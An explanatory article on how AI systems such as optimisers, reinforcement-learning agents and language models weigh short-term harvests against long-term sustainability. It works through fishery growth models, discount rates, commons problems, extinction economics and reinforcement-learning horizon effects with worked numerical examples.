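# Sustainability versus short-term throughput in AI-assisted resource allocation

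## What is being traded off, and what part does the AI play?

Some resources renew themselves, like fish populations, and others can be stored, like water behind a dam, charge in a battery or goods in a warehouse. People who use these resources must decide, each season or each hour, how much to take now and how much to leave. Fishery managers, grid operators and supply planners can hand part of that decision to artificial intelligence (AI) software that estimates how much there is, proposes how much to take, or takes it directly. Sustainability versus short-term throughput is the question of how such software weighs what people can have today against what they could have later.

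The *stock* is the amount of the resource at a given moment, such as tonnes of fish in the sea. *Throughput* is the amount people take or deliver in one period, such as tonnes landed in a year. Throughput is easy to measure and usually brings in the money. The stock is often out of sight, and a manager can keep throughput high for years by depleting it.

### A fishery in numbers

Take a fishing ground that can feed at most 100,000 tonnes of one species. Each year the fleet makes its catch, and *s* is the stock, in tonnes, left in the water afterwards. Before the next season those fish add

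growth = 0.4 · s · (1 − s/100,000).

The 0.4 means that a small, uncrowded stock grows by nearly 40% a year. The bracket is the share of the ground's capacity that the fish have not yet filled, so growth slows as the ground fills. This is the logistic curve, which Johan Hjort and his colleagues first applied to marine species in the 1930s. Milner Schaefer built a fisheries model on it in 1954, and Tsikliras and Froese (2019), in *Maximum Sustainable Yield*, call his model the most widely used of its type.

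| Left in the water (tonnes) | Growth by next season | Stock when next season opens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 13,600 |
| 25,000 | 7,500 | 32,500 |
| 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 75,000 | 7,500 | 82,500 |
| 90,000 | 3,600 | 93,600 |

A catch equal to the growth puts the stock back where it was, so the fleet can repeat it indefinitely. Such a catch is a *sustainable yield*, and every row of the table has one. The largest, which fisheries scientists call the *maximum sustainable yield*, is 10,000 tonnes, from 50,000 left in the water. Growth is highest there because it is proportional to s multiplied by (100,000 − s), and two numbers with a fixed sum have their greatest product when they are equal.

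A manager who opens the season with 60,000 tonnes of fish can take 10,000, leave 50,000, and find 60,000 again next year. The manager could instead take all 60,000 at once, which is six times the sustainable catch, but then no fish would be left to reproduce. Taking 10,000 tonnes a year would bring in the same total by the end of the sixth season and still leave 50,000 tonnes in the sea.

Less drastic overdrawing also loses more catch than it gains. Suppose the fleet takes 50,000 of the 60,000 tonnes, which is 40,000 more than the sustainable catch, and leaves 10,000. The manager must then close the fishery for six seasons, giving up 60,000 tonnes of catch, before the stock is back to just under 60,000. If the fleet leaves only 1,000 tonnes, the same recovery takes fourteen years. A *collapse* is a fall of this kind, to a level from which the stock recovers slowly or not at all. If anything,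 the formula underestimates these recovery times, since one criticism of the simple curve that Tsikliras and Froese list is that it overstates how well depleted stocks recover.

Leaving too many fish is also a failure, though a milder one. With a stock of 90,000 tonnes, the sustainable yield is only 3,600 tonnes a year, and the fleet forgoes 6,400 tonnes of food every season. A catch above the sustainable yield is therefore not always a mistake. A manager who inherits that crowded stock, 93,600 tonnes when the season opens, can take 43,600 tonnes once, leave 50,000, and land 10,000 a year from then on. There is still reason to stop short of the maximum yield, because fishing costs money, and Tsikliras and Froese point out that in most fisheries profit is highest with less fishing than the maximum yield requires.

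The sustainable yield also depends on the size of the stock, so a fixed rule such as "take 10,000 tonnes every year" can fail. If one bad year leaves 40,000 tonnes instead of 50,000, growth falls to 9,600 tonnes. A catch of 10,000 then leaves 39,600, and the gap between catch and growth widens every year after that. The landings give no warning, because the fleet brings in its full 10,000 tonnes for twenty-one seasons before the stock drops below 6,000 tonnes in the twenty-second. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture, adds random good and bad years to the same kind of model. Several of its simulated stocks fell to zero within a century under a fixed quota at the maximum yield, but they recovered from bad years under constant fishing effort, where the catch shrinks when the stock does.

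Some real fish stocks have recovered from overfishing, while others have collapsed. After about two decades of overfishing, lingcod off the Pacific coast of the United States had fallen by 1993 to about 27% of the stock that supports the maximum yield. A rebuilding plan cut catches sharply from 1999, and the stock was officially rebuilt by 2005, though QuantEcon notes that an unusually good generation of young fish helped. *Behavioural patterns behind the demise of the commons across different cultures* cites data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) indicating that about one in four of the world's fisheries collapsed between 1950 and 2000.

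World totals hide this much as the fleet's steady landings did. According to FAO's *SOFIA 2026*, the wild catch was about 92 million tonnes in 2024 and has stayed between 86 and 94 million since the late 1980s. Yet *Habitat loss, pollution, climate change among top threats to world fisheries* (Ozturhan, 2026) reports that the share of stocks FAO classes as biologically sustainable fell from 64.5% in 2021 to 62.4% in 2023. The drop is small, and some of it may be due to changes in how FAO counts, since it used a new method and covered more stocks than before, according to the fisheries certifier MSC (2026).

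### Water, charge and goods

The fishery example applies only partly to other resources, because fish are the only resource discussed here that reproduces.

| Resource | What refills the stock | Does leaving more speed the refill? | What wears out or spoils | Cost of leaving too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | Births and growth | Yes, up to 50,000 tonnes in the example | Nothing, though old fish die | Crowding and low yield |
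| Reservoir | Rain, snowmelt, rivers | No | Storage space, slowly, as silt settles | Water spills over the dam unused |
| Battery | Charging | No | The cells, with use and with age | The cells age while earning nothing |
| Inventory | New orders, after a delay | No | Perishable or dated goods | Storage costs, idle money, waste |

An operator who empties a reservoir in August leaves a town or a power station short of water until the winter rain, but does not reduce the rain itself. Over many years, the sustainable yield is roughly the average inflow minus what evaporates and spills. The main difficulty is the uncertainty of any one year's inflow.

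A battery holds two stocks, its charge and its working life. The operator can replace the charge within hours. The working life can't be renewed, so it has no sustainable yield, only a fixed amount to spread over time. If a battery is good for 5,000 full cycles, one cycle a day uses them up in almost fourteen years and two a day in almost seven. Saving cycles doesn't preserve the battery indefinitely, because cells also deteriorate at rest.

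Warehouse goods are the simplest case of storage. They don't regrow, but a planner who runs out can reorder and wait for delivery. A customer who finds the shelf empty may not come back, and that loss is more like overfishing than the shortage itself is.

### Three jobs for the software

An AI system can forecast the resource stock, recommend an allocation, or allocate the resource itself. These roles differ in who makes the decision and in the consequences of an error.

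Forecasting comes first because nobody can count the fish. In *Navigating sustainability*, Pinnock interviewed Doug Butterworth, a fisheries mathematician at the University of Cape Town, whose principle is to take the interest and leave the capital. But the estimate of the stock arrives only once a year and may be off by 20% either way. A forecasting system is meant to reduce that error, and a person or a separate rule then sets the catch. How much the error matters depends on the rule. Suppose the manager of the example fishery always aims to leave 50,000 tonnes but overestimates the stock by 20% every year. The fishery settles at about 40,000 tonnes left and a catch of 9,600 tonnes, a loss of 4%. Under a fixed quota of 10,000 tonnes, a stock that started at the same 40,000 tonnes fell to zero.

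An *AI recommender* proposes an allocation to a person or organisation that decides. It may propose a single number, such as this year's catch, or a standing rule. *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (2024) covers standing rules, which are formulas fixed in advance that turn an estimate of the fish stock into a permitted catch. In that study, rules with very different shapes gave almost the same yield, so the people in charge can choose among them on other grounds.

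An *AI agent* carries out the allocation itself. A battery controller that responds to the grid every few seconds must work this way because no person could approve each step. The textbook section *Sustainability* similarly distinguishes, within computational sustainability, between models that support decisions offline and modules embedded in real-time monitoring and control.

### Three kinds of system

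These jobs say nothing about how the software arrives at its answer. Three methods recur, and each can do any of the jobs.

A *numerical optimiser* uses an explicit model of the resource, an *objective* (the quantity to maximise) and a set of limits to search for the plan with the best score. Given the growth formula above and the objective of maximising the repeatable catch, it returns 50,000 tonnes. Its answer is only as good as the formula. Exact methods also become unworkable as the number of possible states and actions grows.

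*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error. The system observes the state of an environment, usually a simulation, takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many rounds adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) applies this to a fishery, where the state is the number of fish, the action is the quota, and the reward is the catch. Fish left in the water earn reward only through the later catches they make possible, so whether the system learns to conserve them depends on how much weight training gives to those catches.

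*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent to manage a simple simulated fishery without giving it the growth model. It then compared the agent with the mathematically optimal policy, which is to stop fishing when the stock is below a target and catch everything above it. Over 100 simulated runs, the agent's total reward was indistinguishable from the optimum, and it left slightly more fish in the water than the optimal policy would. The comparison was possible because the problem had a known solution, which also limits how much the result shows.

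The same work shows that one system can play different roles. In the simulation, the software set the quotas itself. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues then used it as a recommender and examined the quotas it would have proposed for Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014, when the stock fell markedly and catches came down only slowly. The software's quotas were well below the actual catch for most of those years, and it would have closed the fishery as the decline continued. The researchers say there is no way to know whether the hake would then have recovered.

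A *language model* is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to follow instructions. A manager can describe the fishery to it in words and ask how much to catch. This is easy because nobody has to write down a growth formula or a reward, but it also makes the model hard to check, since its objective is only implied by the request and the training. A request to "maximise this season's landings" and a request to "manage the fishery well" may produce different catches from identical figures. A language model that is given a role and a series of such decisions to make is called a *language-model agent*. Language models and optimisers can overlap, since a language model with access to a computer can write and run an optimiser.

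### Impatience and the commons

A stock can run down for two different reasons, and software that helps with one may not help with the other. Suppose overfishing has reduced the example fishery to 25,000 tonnes after the catch. Leaving one more tonne in the water then adds about 1.2 tonnes to next year's stock.

A sole owner who leaves a tonne of fish in the water gets all 1.2 tonnes next year. Leaving the fish is the better choice unless the owner values a tonne next year at less than about 0.83 of a tonne now. An owner who takes the fish anyway is impatient, and the remedy is to give later benefits more weight, which economists express as a discount rate.

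Now suppose ten fleets share the fishing ground. Each keeps whatever it catches today, while any fish it leaves in the water add to next year's catch, which all ten share equally. A fleet that leaves a tonne behind gets back 0.12 tonnes next year, and the other nine get the rest. For restraint to be worthwhile, the fleet would have to value a tonne next year at more than eight times a tonne today. Even fleets that care about the future as much as the present will therefore fish the stock down, because each bears only a tenth of the resulting loss from its own catch.

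Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced overfishing to this arrangement. *Exacerbating the Tragedy of the Commons* restates his reasoning that fish left in the sea are worth nothing to a fisher who can't be sure of finding them later. The biologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its popular name, the tragedy of the commons, in 1968. The fleets share a *common-pool resource*, meaning one that many can draw on and that each user's withdrawal reduces for the others.

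Overuse of a shared resource depends on how many users there are and whether they can keep others out. An economics text on the FAO's website shows this with a one-season fishing model that ignores regrowth and assumes each extra boat lowers the average catch. If anyone may enter, boats keep arriving until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat, and the fleet ends up twice the most profitable size. If a closed group of N fishers shares the ground and each decides alone, the fleet is 2N/(N + 1) times the most profitable size, which is a third too large with two fishers and 82% too large with ten.

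The two failures can look the same to an observer, because a sole owner who gave later seasons no weight would fish as hard as an unregulated fleet. Heavy use doesn't prove either failure, since the FAO text allows that a high rate of exploitation may be part of a plan that maximises a country's welfare. The two failures also need different remedies. The impatient owner needs to give later seasons more weight, while the ten fleets need a limit that binds all of them or an agreement they can enforce.

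An AI recommender that aims to maximise the catch of one of those ten fleets over the next fifty years could therefore advise heavy fishing now and be right given that objective. Its horizon is long enough, but its objective leaves out the other nine fleets. Shared-fishery experiments with several language-model agents test for that second failure, so an agent that does badly in them may still manage a reservoir with a single owner well.

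## How does the value placed on the future decide how much to take now?

With 25,000 tonnes left in the water, the sole owner of the example fishery does better to leave one more tonne if a tonne next year is worth more than about 0.83 of a tonne now. Resource economists turn that comparison into a general rule. The owner supplies one number for it, the *discount rate* i, which is the yearly rate at which later benefits lose weight. At 5%, a tonne next year counts as 1/1.05, or about 0.95, of a tonne today. Designers of reinforcement-learning systems set a multiplier like this 0.95 directly and call it the discount factor.

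Suppose for now that fish sell at a constant price and cost nothing to catch. If the owner sells a tonne today and invests the money at the rate i, next year it will buy 1 + i tonnes. A tonne left in the water becomes one tonne plus the *marginal growth rate*, meaning the extra growth that one more tonne of stock brings. The owner gains by leaving fish in the water as long as they grow faster than the money would, and should stop where the two returns are equal. For the example fishery the marginal growth rate is the slope of the growth curve, 0.4 · (1 − s/50,000). Setting it equal to i and solving for s gives

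s = 50,000 · (1 − i/0.4).

An owner who does not discount the future leaves 50,000 tonnes and takes the maximum sustainable yield. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner leaves 43,750 tonnes and catches about 9,844 a year. At 20%, those figures fall to 25,000 and 7,500. At 40% or more, the formula gives zero or less, and the owner sells the whole stock because even the last few fish, which multiply fastest, grow no faster than the money from selling them would.

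At a 5% discount rate, an owner gains by reducing the stock from 50,000 tonnes to 43,750. The owner lands an extra 6,250 tonnes once and about 156 tonnes less in every later year, which is equivalent to losing 3,125 tonnes today (156.25/0.05). A second cut of the same size, to 37,500, loses more than it gains, because it brings in another 6,250 tonnes but lowers the catch by a further 469 tonnes a year, equivalent to losing 9,375 tonnes today.

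### Fishing costs

Boats burn fuel searching for fish, and the search takes longer as fish become scarcer. A tonne of fish left in the water therefore benefits its owner both by breeding and by making other fish cheaper to catch. Munro and Sumaila (2015), in *On the Contributions of Colin Clark to Fisheries Economics*, give the fuller rule, in which the marginal growth rate plus this cost saving must equal the discount rate.

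Suppose that catching a tonne of fish in the example fishery costs as much as it sells for when 20,000 tonnes remain, and half as much when 40,000 remain. The best stock to leave then changes considerably.

| Discount rate | Left in the water, no costs (tonnes) | Yearly catch | Left in the water, with costs (tonnes) | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 10,000 | about 58,600 | about 9,700 |
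| 5% | 43,750 | 9,844 | about 54,500 | about 9,900 |
| 20% | 25,000 | 7,500 | about 44,400 | about 9,900 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 | about 35,900 | about 9,200 |

With these costs, an owner who discounts the future at 5% leaves more fish in the water than the maximum yield requires, and one who discounts it at 40% still leaves over a third of the stock the fishing ground can support. Even the most impatient owner would stop fishing once the stock fell to 20,000 tonnes, as would an unregulated fleet, because below that level a tonne costs more to catch than it sells for.

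In *Mathematics and Resource Management*, the mathematician Colin Clark (2013) calculates that floor as the cost of fishing effort divided by the price of fish and by how easily the gear catches them. If the price doubles, the floor in the example drops to 10,000 tonnes. Better fish-finding software, or anything else that makes fish cheaper to find, also lowers the floor.

In the simplest version of the model, the owner should also reach the target as fast as possible. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues used this policy as their benchmark. It requires closure when the resource is below the target, which Munro and Sumaila call draconian. They think readers are right to feel uneasy about it.

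### Can extinction be profitable?

In 1962 the economists James Crutchfield and Arnold Zellner concluded from a study of Pacific halibut that a sole owner would never push a stock below the level of maximum sustainable yield, however high the discount rate. If they were right, private ownership would be enough to prevent biological overfishing. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* and a companion article in *Science*, Clark (1973) argued that an owner could rationally destroy the stock.

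Fishing a species to extinction is the most profitable choice only if the last fish is still worth catching and the discount rate is high compared with r, the fastest rate at which the species can grow (0.4 in the example fishery). If costs do not depend on the stock, any discount rate above r is high enough. Clark's stricter condition, a rate above 2r, allows for costs that do depend on the stock. Breeding can return at most r a year, and if costs fall with abundance in the usual way, the saving on costs can add at most another r.

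Clark estimated that a discount rate of 10 to 20% would be enough to cause the blue whale's extinction, as Stier and Bishop (1976) report in *Private Property, Market Trade, and Wildlife Conservation*. Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, reconstructs the example with a maximum growth rate of about 10% a year, so Clark's range runs from roughly the whale's maximum growth rate to twice that rate. Commercial investors often ask for returns in this range.

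Economists replied mainly by questioning the first condition. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) responded to a related model by Vernon Smith, in which slow growth alone could drive a species extinct. Sinn showed that if the catch per fisher falls towards zero as the fish disappear, the cost of catching the last fish becomes infinite, so extinction is never profitable, even for a species that hardly grows. He allowed an exception for fish that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, which boats may be able to catch cheaply until none are left.

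The dispute resumed in 2007, when Quentin Grafton, Tom Kompas and Ray Hilborn published a study of four fisheries: two Pacific tunas, Australian tiger prawns and orange roughy. According to the University of Washington, where Hilborn works, they found that fishing becomes unprofitable long before the fish run out. Once stocks reached the most profitable size, the fleets needed 20 to 30% less effort for the same or a slightly smaller catch. Clark, Munro and Sumaila objected in 2010. In a comment on their article, *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, Grafton and his co-authors replied that the best stock size may still be above the size that gives the maximum yield, even if the fish grow in number very slowly and the discount rate is much higher.

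Both sides used the same kind of catch equation, in which the catch is proportional to E^α · x^β. E is fishing effort, x is the stock, and the exponents measure how strongly the catch responds to each. Clark showed that if α + β is greater than 1, extinction is never the most profitable plan. If the sum is 1 or less, extinction is the most profitable plan under some combination of prices, costs and discount rate. Munro and Sumaila add that for one of the four fisheries, the 2007 paper's own estimate of the sum was exactly 1. They were Clark's co-authors in the dispute, so this is one side's account, but it narrows the disagreement to two exponents that researchers can estimate for each fishery.

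Rising costs can also fail to protect a species that needs a minimum population to survive. Berck (1979), in *Open Access and Extinction*, compares that minimum with the smallest population worth exploiting. If the example species could not recover once it fell below 25,000 tonnes, a fleet that stopped fishing at 20,000 tonnes would be too late to save it.

Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, found that the same danger of extinction exists under a sole owner, at any discount rate, if the stock is already close to the minimum. Fish near that threshold multiply so slowly that the profits from rebuilding arrive too late to be worth much. She also found that a large starting stock can be safe even when the discount rate exceeds the growth rate, if each extra tonne landed is worth less than the one before. An optimiser with one fixed objective could therefore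 recommend conserving a healthy stock and fishing a depleted one to extinction.

These results count only the value of fish that are sold. Fisher (1987), in *Aspects of Species Extinction*, adds a value for the living stock, for instance as a store of genetic information. If each tonne in the water brings a yearly benefit worth 2% of its market price, an owner who discounts at 5% should behave like one who discounts at 3%. In the version without costs, this raises the stock to leave from 43,750 to 46,250 tonnes. Some of the benefit goes to people who will never see the animal but want it to exist. A private owner can't charge them for that, so the owner has no reason to include it in a privately run optimiser.

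### Where discount rates come from

A company usually takes its rate from what the money could earn elsewhere, and adds something if it may lose the resource. Stier and Bishop point out that insecure land rights can encourage owners to liquidate their wildlife. A government has no such obvious figure. Economists usually build one from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928):

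discount rate = ρ + η · g.

Here ρ is *pure time preference*, the weight that a benefit loses merely by coming later, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, and η measures how much less an extra pound is worth to someone richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. The second term discounts later benefits because the people who receive them will probably be better off than people today. Ramsey accepted that reason for discounting but considered pure time preference ethically indefensible.

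The best-known dispute over these numbers is about climate change. The *Stern Review*, which Nicholas Stern led for the British government in 2006, used a ρ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. In his 2007 review of it, William Nordhaus preferred a ρ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with growth of 2% gives a rate of 5.5%. A million dollars of damage a hundred years from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate and about $4,700 at Nordhaus's. Stern therefore called for deep, early cuts in emissions, and Nordhaus for modest cuts that grow over time.

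Stern argued on ethical grounds that the only good reason to discount future people is the chance that they will not exist. His rate of 0.1% a year implies an almost 10% chance of human extinction per century. Growiec and Prettner (2025) also treat extinction risk as an indispensable part of the discount rate, whereas people can partly or fully offset the risk of their own death by having children. Nordhaus argued from people's actual behavior. If ordinary investments return 5.5%, a government that accepts a 1.4% return on climate projects leaves future generations less than it could have with the same money.

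The choice of discount rate needs the most care when a resource renews slowly. If fishing cost nothing, the owner of the example fishery would leave 48,250 tonnes in the water at Stern's rate and 43,125 at Nordhaus's, and the yearly catches would differ by less than 2%. For a species on the same ground that grows by at most 4% a year, the owner would leave 32,500 tonnes at Stern's rate and none at Nordhaus's.

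### Rates that fall with distance

A single discount rate, even a moderate one, gives the distant future almost no weight, and several economists have looked for alternatives. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that uncertainty about the right rate is a reason to use lower rates for later years. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. Averaging the weights these rates give to a benefit ten years away is equivalent to using a single rate of 3.5%. For a benefit a hundred years away, the equivalent rate is 1.7%, because the weight at 7% is close to zero and nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a schedule of rates that starts at 3.5% and falls to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

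*Hyperbolic discounting* also gives a falling rate, but here the rate falls because people are very impatient about the next year and much less so about a year in the distant future. Psychologists use it to describe how people actually choose. One common version weights a benefit t years away by 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. Researchers have since looked for time preferences in language models' choices too.

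Plans made this way tend not to be carried out. Take a manager with a k of 0.3 and the example fishery at 25,000 tonnes, where 100 tonnes left in the water become 120 a year later. Today the manager prefers the 100, because 120 tonnes next year count as only 92. If the same choice is ten years away, the manager prefers to wait, because 100 tonnes in year ten count as 25 and 120 in year eleven as almost 28. So the manager sincerely plans to start conserving in ten years. But when year ten arrives, the 120 tonnes are again a year away and count as only 92, so the manager takes the 100.

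A discount rate that depends only on the distance from today, unless it is constant, can lead a planner to change course later without having learned anything new. Weitzman's schedule can avoid this flaw, because a planner who later changes course may have learned the true rate by then.

Graciela Chichilnisky, in *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development* (1996), began from two requirements. The near future must not settle every choice whatever happens later, as it does under ordinary discounting, and the distant future must not settle every choice either. She showed that a criterion meeting both scores a plan in two parts:

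score = θ · (discounted sum of benefits) + (1 − θ) · (benefit in the very long run),

with θ between 0 and 1. A plan that empties the fishery gets nothing for the second part.

The criterion is hard to use because there may be no best plan. At a 5% discount rate, the owner could keep the stock at 43,750 tonnes for a century and then let it rise permanently to 50,000. Waiting two centuries scores better, since the long-run part of the score is the same and the sacrifice comes later. Any further delay raises the score again, but never rebuilding the stock lowers the long-run part. An optimiser with this objective would therefore recommend conservation but keep postponing it.

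### The case for taking more now

Ramsey's formula can justify using a resource very fast when people are in need. Suppose the crops near the fishery have failed and households expect to have twice as much to eat next year. With an η of 1, a tonne of fish now is worth two next year. That is a discount rate of 100% for this year, far above the rate at which the fish stock can grow. The village should draw down the stock, though not all of it, since each meal makes the next less urgent.

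Poverty can have the same effect without a crisis. Stier and Bishop note that small users without access to credit may be unable to afford conservation, particularly in low-income countries. A loan or food aid may then save more fish than a stricter quota.

Robert Solow and John Hartwick made a broader argument in the 1970s, writing about oil and minerals. Solow held that a generation owes its successors the capacity to live as well as it did, not any particular resource. Hartwick showed that, under certain conditions, a society can use up an exhaustible resource and keep its consumption constant forever, as long as it invests the net income from the resource in machines, buildings and other productive assets. Economists use the term *weak sustainability* for the underlying view that natural and man-made capital can replace each other, so only their total matters.

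When a stock grows slowly, selling all of it now can bring in more than harvesting it sustainably. Suppose the season opens with 51,000 tonnes of the species that grows by at most 4%. The owner can catch 1,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. An owner who instead sells all 51,000 tonnes at an unchanged price and earns 5% a year on the money receives the value of 2,550 tonnes a year, also indefinitely. Selling all 60,000 tonnes of the faster-growing fish in the main example would bring in much less than harvesting it, because the owner would receive the value of 3,000 tonnes a year instead of 10,000.

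The argument for taking more now depends on somebody investing the money. Norway has saved much of its oil revenue in a public fund, while Nauru mined out most of its phosphate and then lost most of the trust fund that was meant to replace it. A system that maximises the discounted value of catches uses a discount rate based on the assumption that money taken early earns a return, so it will recommend the same catch even if the owner spends everything.

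### Stocks without substitutes

On the opposing view, *strong sustainability*, people must preserve some natural stocks for their own sake or because nothing else can do what they do. Herman Daly, the economist most closely associated with this view, often used the example of fishing, where more boats do not bring in more fish once fish are scarce. *Discounting ethics and options for maintaining biodiversity and ecosystem integrity* lists assumptions that ordinary discounting applies to living systems, including that every form of capital can replace every other, euro for euro, and that people can reinvest in nature later with guaranteed returns. Neither assumption is safe for a species, because money cannot bring it back after extinction.

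Fisher shows that irreversible loss matters even if one accepts the economic approach. Suppose developing a forest is worth 20 this year and 100 later. Leaving it alone is worth nothing this year, and later either nothing or 180, with equal chances. An owner who waits will learn which case is true, and can then develop the poor forest for 100 or keep the good one at 180. Waiting is therefore worth 140 on average, against 120 for developing now. Many planning models replace an uncertain future with its average, which here would value the undeveloped forest at 90 and make development seem the better choice. This method leaves out the value of waiting to learn more.

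This still leaves open which stocks belong on the protected list. Owe and Baum, in *The Ethics of Sustainability for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that anyone who calls for sustainability should say what is to be sustained and why, for how long, and how much effort it deserves. The last point matters because, as in the example fishery, a catch can be sustainable and still fall far short of what the stock could yield. They treat sustainability as a minimum standard and making the future as good as possible as a more ambitious goal.

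They themselves hold that a person's life matters equally in 2021 and in 22021, that some nonhuman beings or ecosystems matter for their own sake, and that both points call for great effort on behalf of the distant future. They acknowledge that a reader with other ethical principles may disagree. Valuing lives equally across time excludes pure time preference but leaves the rest of Ramsey's formula in place, so a planner who accepts this equality may still discount because later people will be richer. Valuing fish for their own sake changes the calculation more directly, because the stock then counts even if nobody ever catches it.

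Work on AI has mostly left open how much to value the future. In September 2021 Owe and Baum collected 82 publications on AI and sustainability, and 74 of them gave no time scale. Seven referred to "future generations" and one to the years from 1990 to 2028. Fifty-six treated only humans as valuable for their own sake, and none specified how much effort sustainability deserves. The literature has grown since, so these shares may have changed. An optimiser can't use a phrase like "future generations" as a discount rate, so a developer with no other guidance will have to choose the rate.

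## Why can a system built to plan ahead still run a resource down?

Setting the discount rate at 5% does not ensure that a system gives the future enough weight. That also depends on when its plan stops, how long its time steps are, how its training runs end, how accurate its growth model is and what it measures. Any of these can lead it to overfish the example fishery without anyone intending it.

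### Plans that end

An optimiser usually plans for a fixed number of seasons. If a full fishery holds 100,000 tonnes when the first season opens, and the goal is the largest total catch over ten seasons without discounting, the best plan takes 50,000 tonnes in the first season, because growth is highest with 50,000 left in the water. It then takes 10,000 in each of the next eight seasons and all 60,000 that remain in the tenth, for a total of 190,000 tonnes. Taking only 10,000 in the tenth season would leave 50,000 tonnes in the sea, but the optimiser rejects that plan because its total catch is only 140,000 and the fish left over don't count towards the goal.

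Reinforcement learning agents can also learn to disregard what happens after a known end point. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to travel as far as possible in 300 time steps, and included the remaining time in its input. The robot learned to hop forward efficiently and to dive just before the end, which would have made it fall if the simulation had continued. In a smaller example from the paper, a jump earns one point but leads into a trap that costs a point at every later step, so the best policy is to wait and jump at the last moment.

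The usual remedy is an *end value*, the value a finite plan assigns to the stock that remains when it ends. A fixed price per remaining tonne does not work well. If the plan values each remaining tonne at 0.9 times the price of a landed tonne, it harvests the whole stock in the last season. At 1.1 times the price it harvests nothing that season, and at exactly the landed price every catch scores the same. A fixed price is the same for every tonne, although an extra tonne adds much more growth to a small stock than to a large one.

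A better end value follows from what the fish will be worth next year. If s tonnes remain after the last catch, s + growth tonnes will be there when the next season opens. At a discount rate of 5%, they are worth

end value = (s + growth)/1.05

today. One more tonne left in the water raises this by (1 + 0.4 · (1 − s/50,000))/1.05. That is about 1.33 landed tonnes when the sea is almost empty, exactly 1 at 43,750 tonnes and about 0.88 at 60,000. The last season therefore leaves 43,750 tonnes, just as an owner with no last season would.

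The formula seems to assume that the owner sells the whole stock a year later. An owner who keeps fishing would leave 43,750 tonnes again and sell only the excess, so the fishery is worth about 146,000 tonnes more than the formula gives. But that amount is the same for any final stock near the target, so leaving it out doesn't change the decision.

Replanning can also help. A manager who makes a new ten-season plan every year and carries out only its first season never reaches the last season, when the plan would have them take everything. In the example fishery, even a two-season plan renewed every year leaves 50,000 tonnes each time, because the benefit of leaving a fish comes within a year. But if a species first breeds at age eight, a two-season plan is too short to include any offspring from the young fish left in the water.

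### Discount factors and time steps

The discount factor in reinforcement learning applies to each time step, and designers often use 0.99. People often read a factor γ as a planning horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps, so 0.99 gives a horizon of about 100 steps. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) describes this conversion for some planning programs. The table shows what that means for steps of different lengths, if the fish still breed once a year and cost nothing to catch.

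| Length of a step | 100 steps last | Weight of a benefit one year away, at 0.99 per step | Stock left in the water (tonnes) | Factor needed to keep 95% weight after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 100 years | 0.99 | about 48,700 | 0.95 |
| Month | about 8 years | 0.89 | about 34,000 | 0.9957 |
| Week | about 2 years | 0.59 | 0 | 0.9990 |
| Day | about 3 months | 0.03 | 0 | 0.99986 |
| Hour | about 4 days | practically 0 | 0 | 0.999994 |

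A discount factor of 0.99 per weekly step gives a planning horizon of about two years, which is longer than the breeding cycle of fish that breed every year. However, it also amounts to a discount rate of 69% a year, and the stock never grows by more than 40% a year, so the best plan under that factor is to sell all the fish. With the same factor, a controller that manages a reservoir hour by hour would give water needed in two months about one two-millionth of the weight it gives water needed now.

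Raising the factor to 0.999994 corrects the weights but makes learning much harder. Most reinforcement-learning systems keep a *value estimate* for each state, which is the total discounted future reward they expect from it. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows the difficulty with a loop of three states, where one move earns 3 points and the other two earn none. At a factor of 0.8, the states have values of 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. At 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and worst state is still about 2, and only such gaps matter for choosing an action, but each estimate now includes a constant of 100. At 0.999994, the constant would be about 167,000.

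The software has to learn that constant from noisy rewards, and small errors in its estimate can hide the gaps. *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance* (2020) traces the slowness of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to this constant. With two common settings for how strongly each observation changes the estimates, the mean squared error after n observations can shrink as slowly as 1/n^(2(1−γ)), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, halving the mean squared error could take 2^50 (about a quadrillion) times as many observations.

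One repair is to subtract the average reward from every reward before learning. In the three-state loop, the values then become 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. Naik and colleagues found that, on a queueing problem, a system trained this way did not get worse as the discount factor approached 1. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested the method on larger tasks involving simulated robots and games. It helped there too, but performance still fell at high discount factors, though less sharply than without it.

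### Errors that add up

Another difficulty comes from how the software learns its value estimates. Usually, it corrects each estimate towards the reward it has just received plus its own estimate for the next state, so any error in that next estimate carries over. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) shows that without discounting, along a fixed chain of states whose final value is known, the error in a state's value is exactly the sum of all the one-step errors after it.

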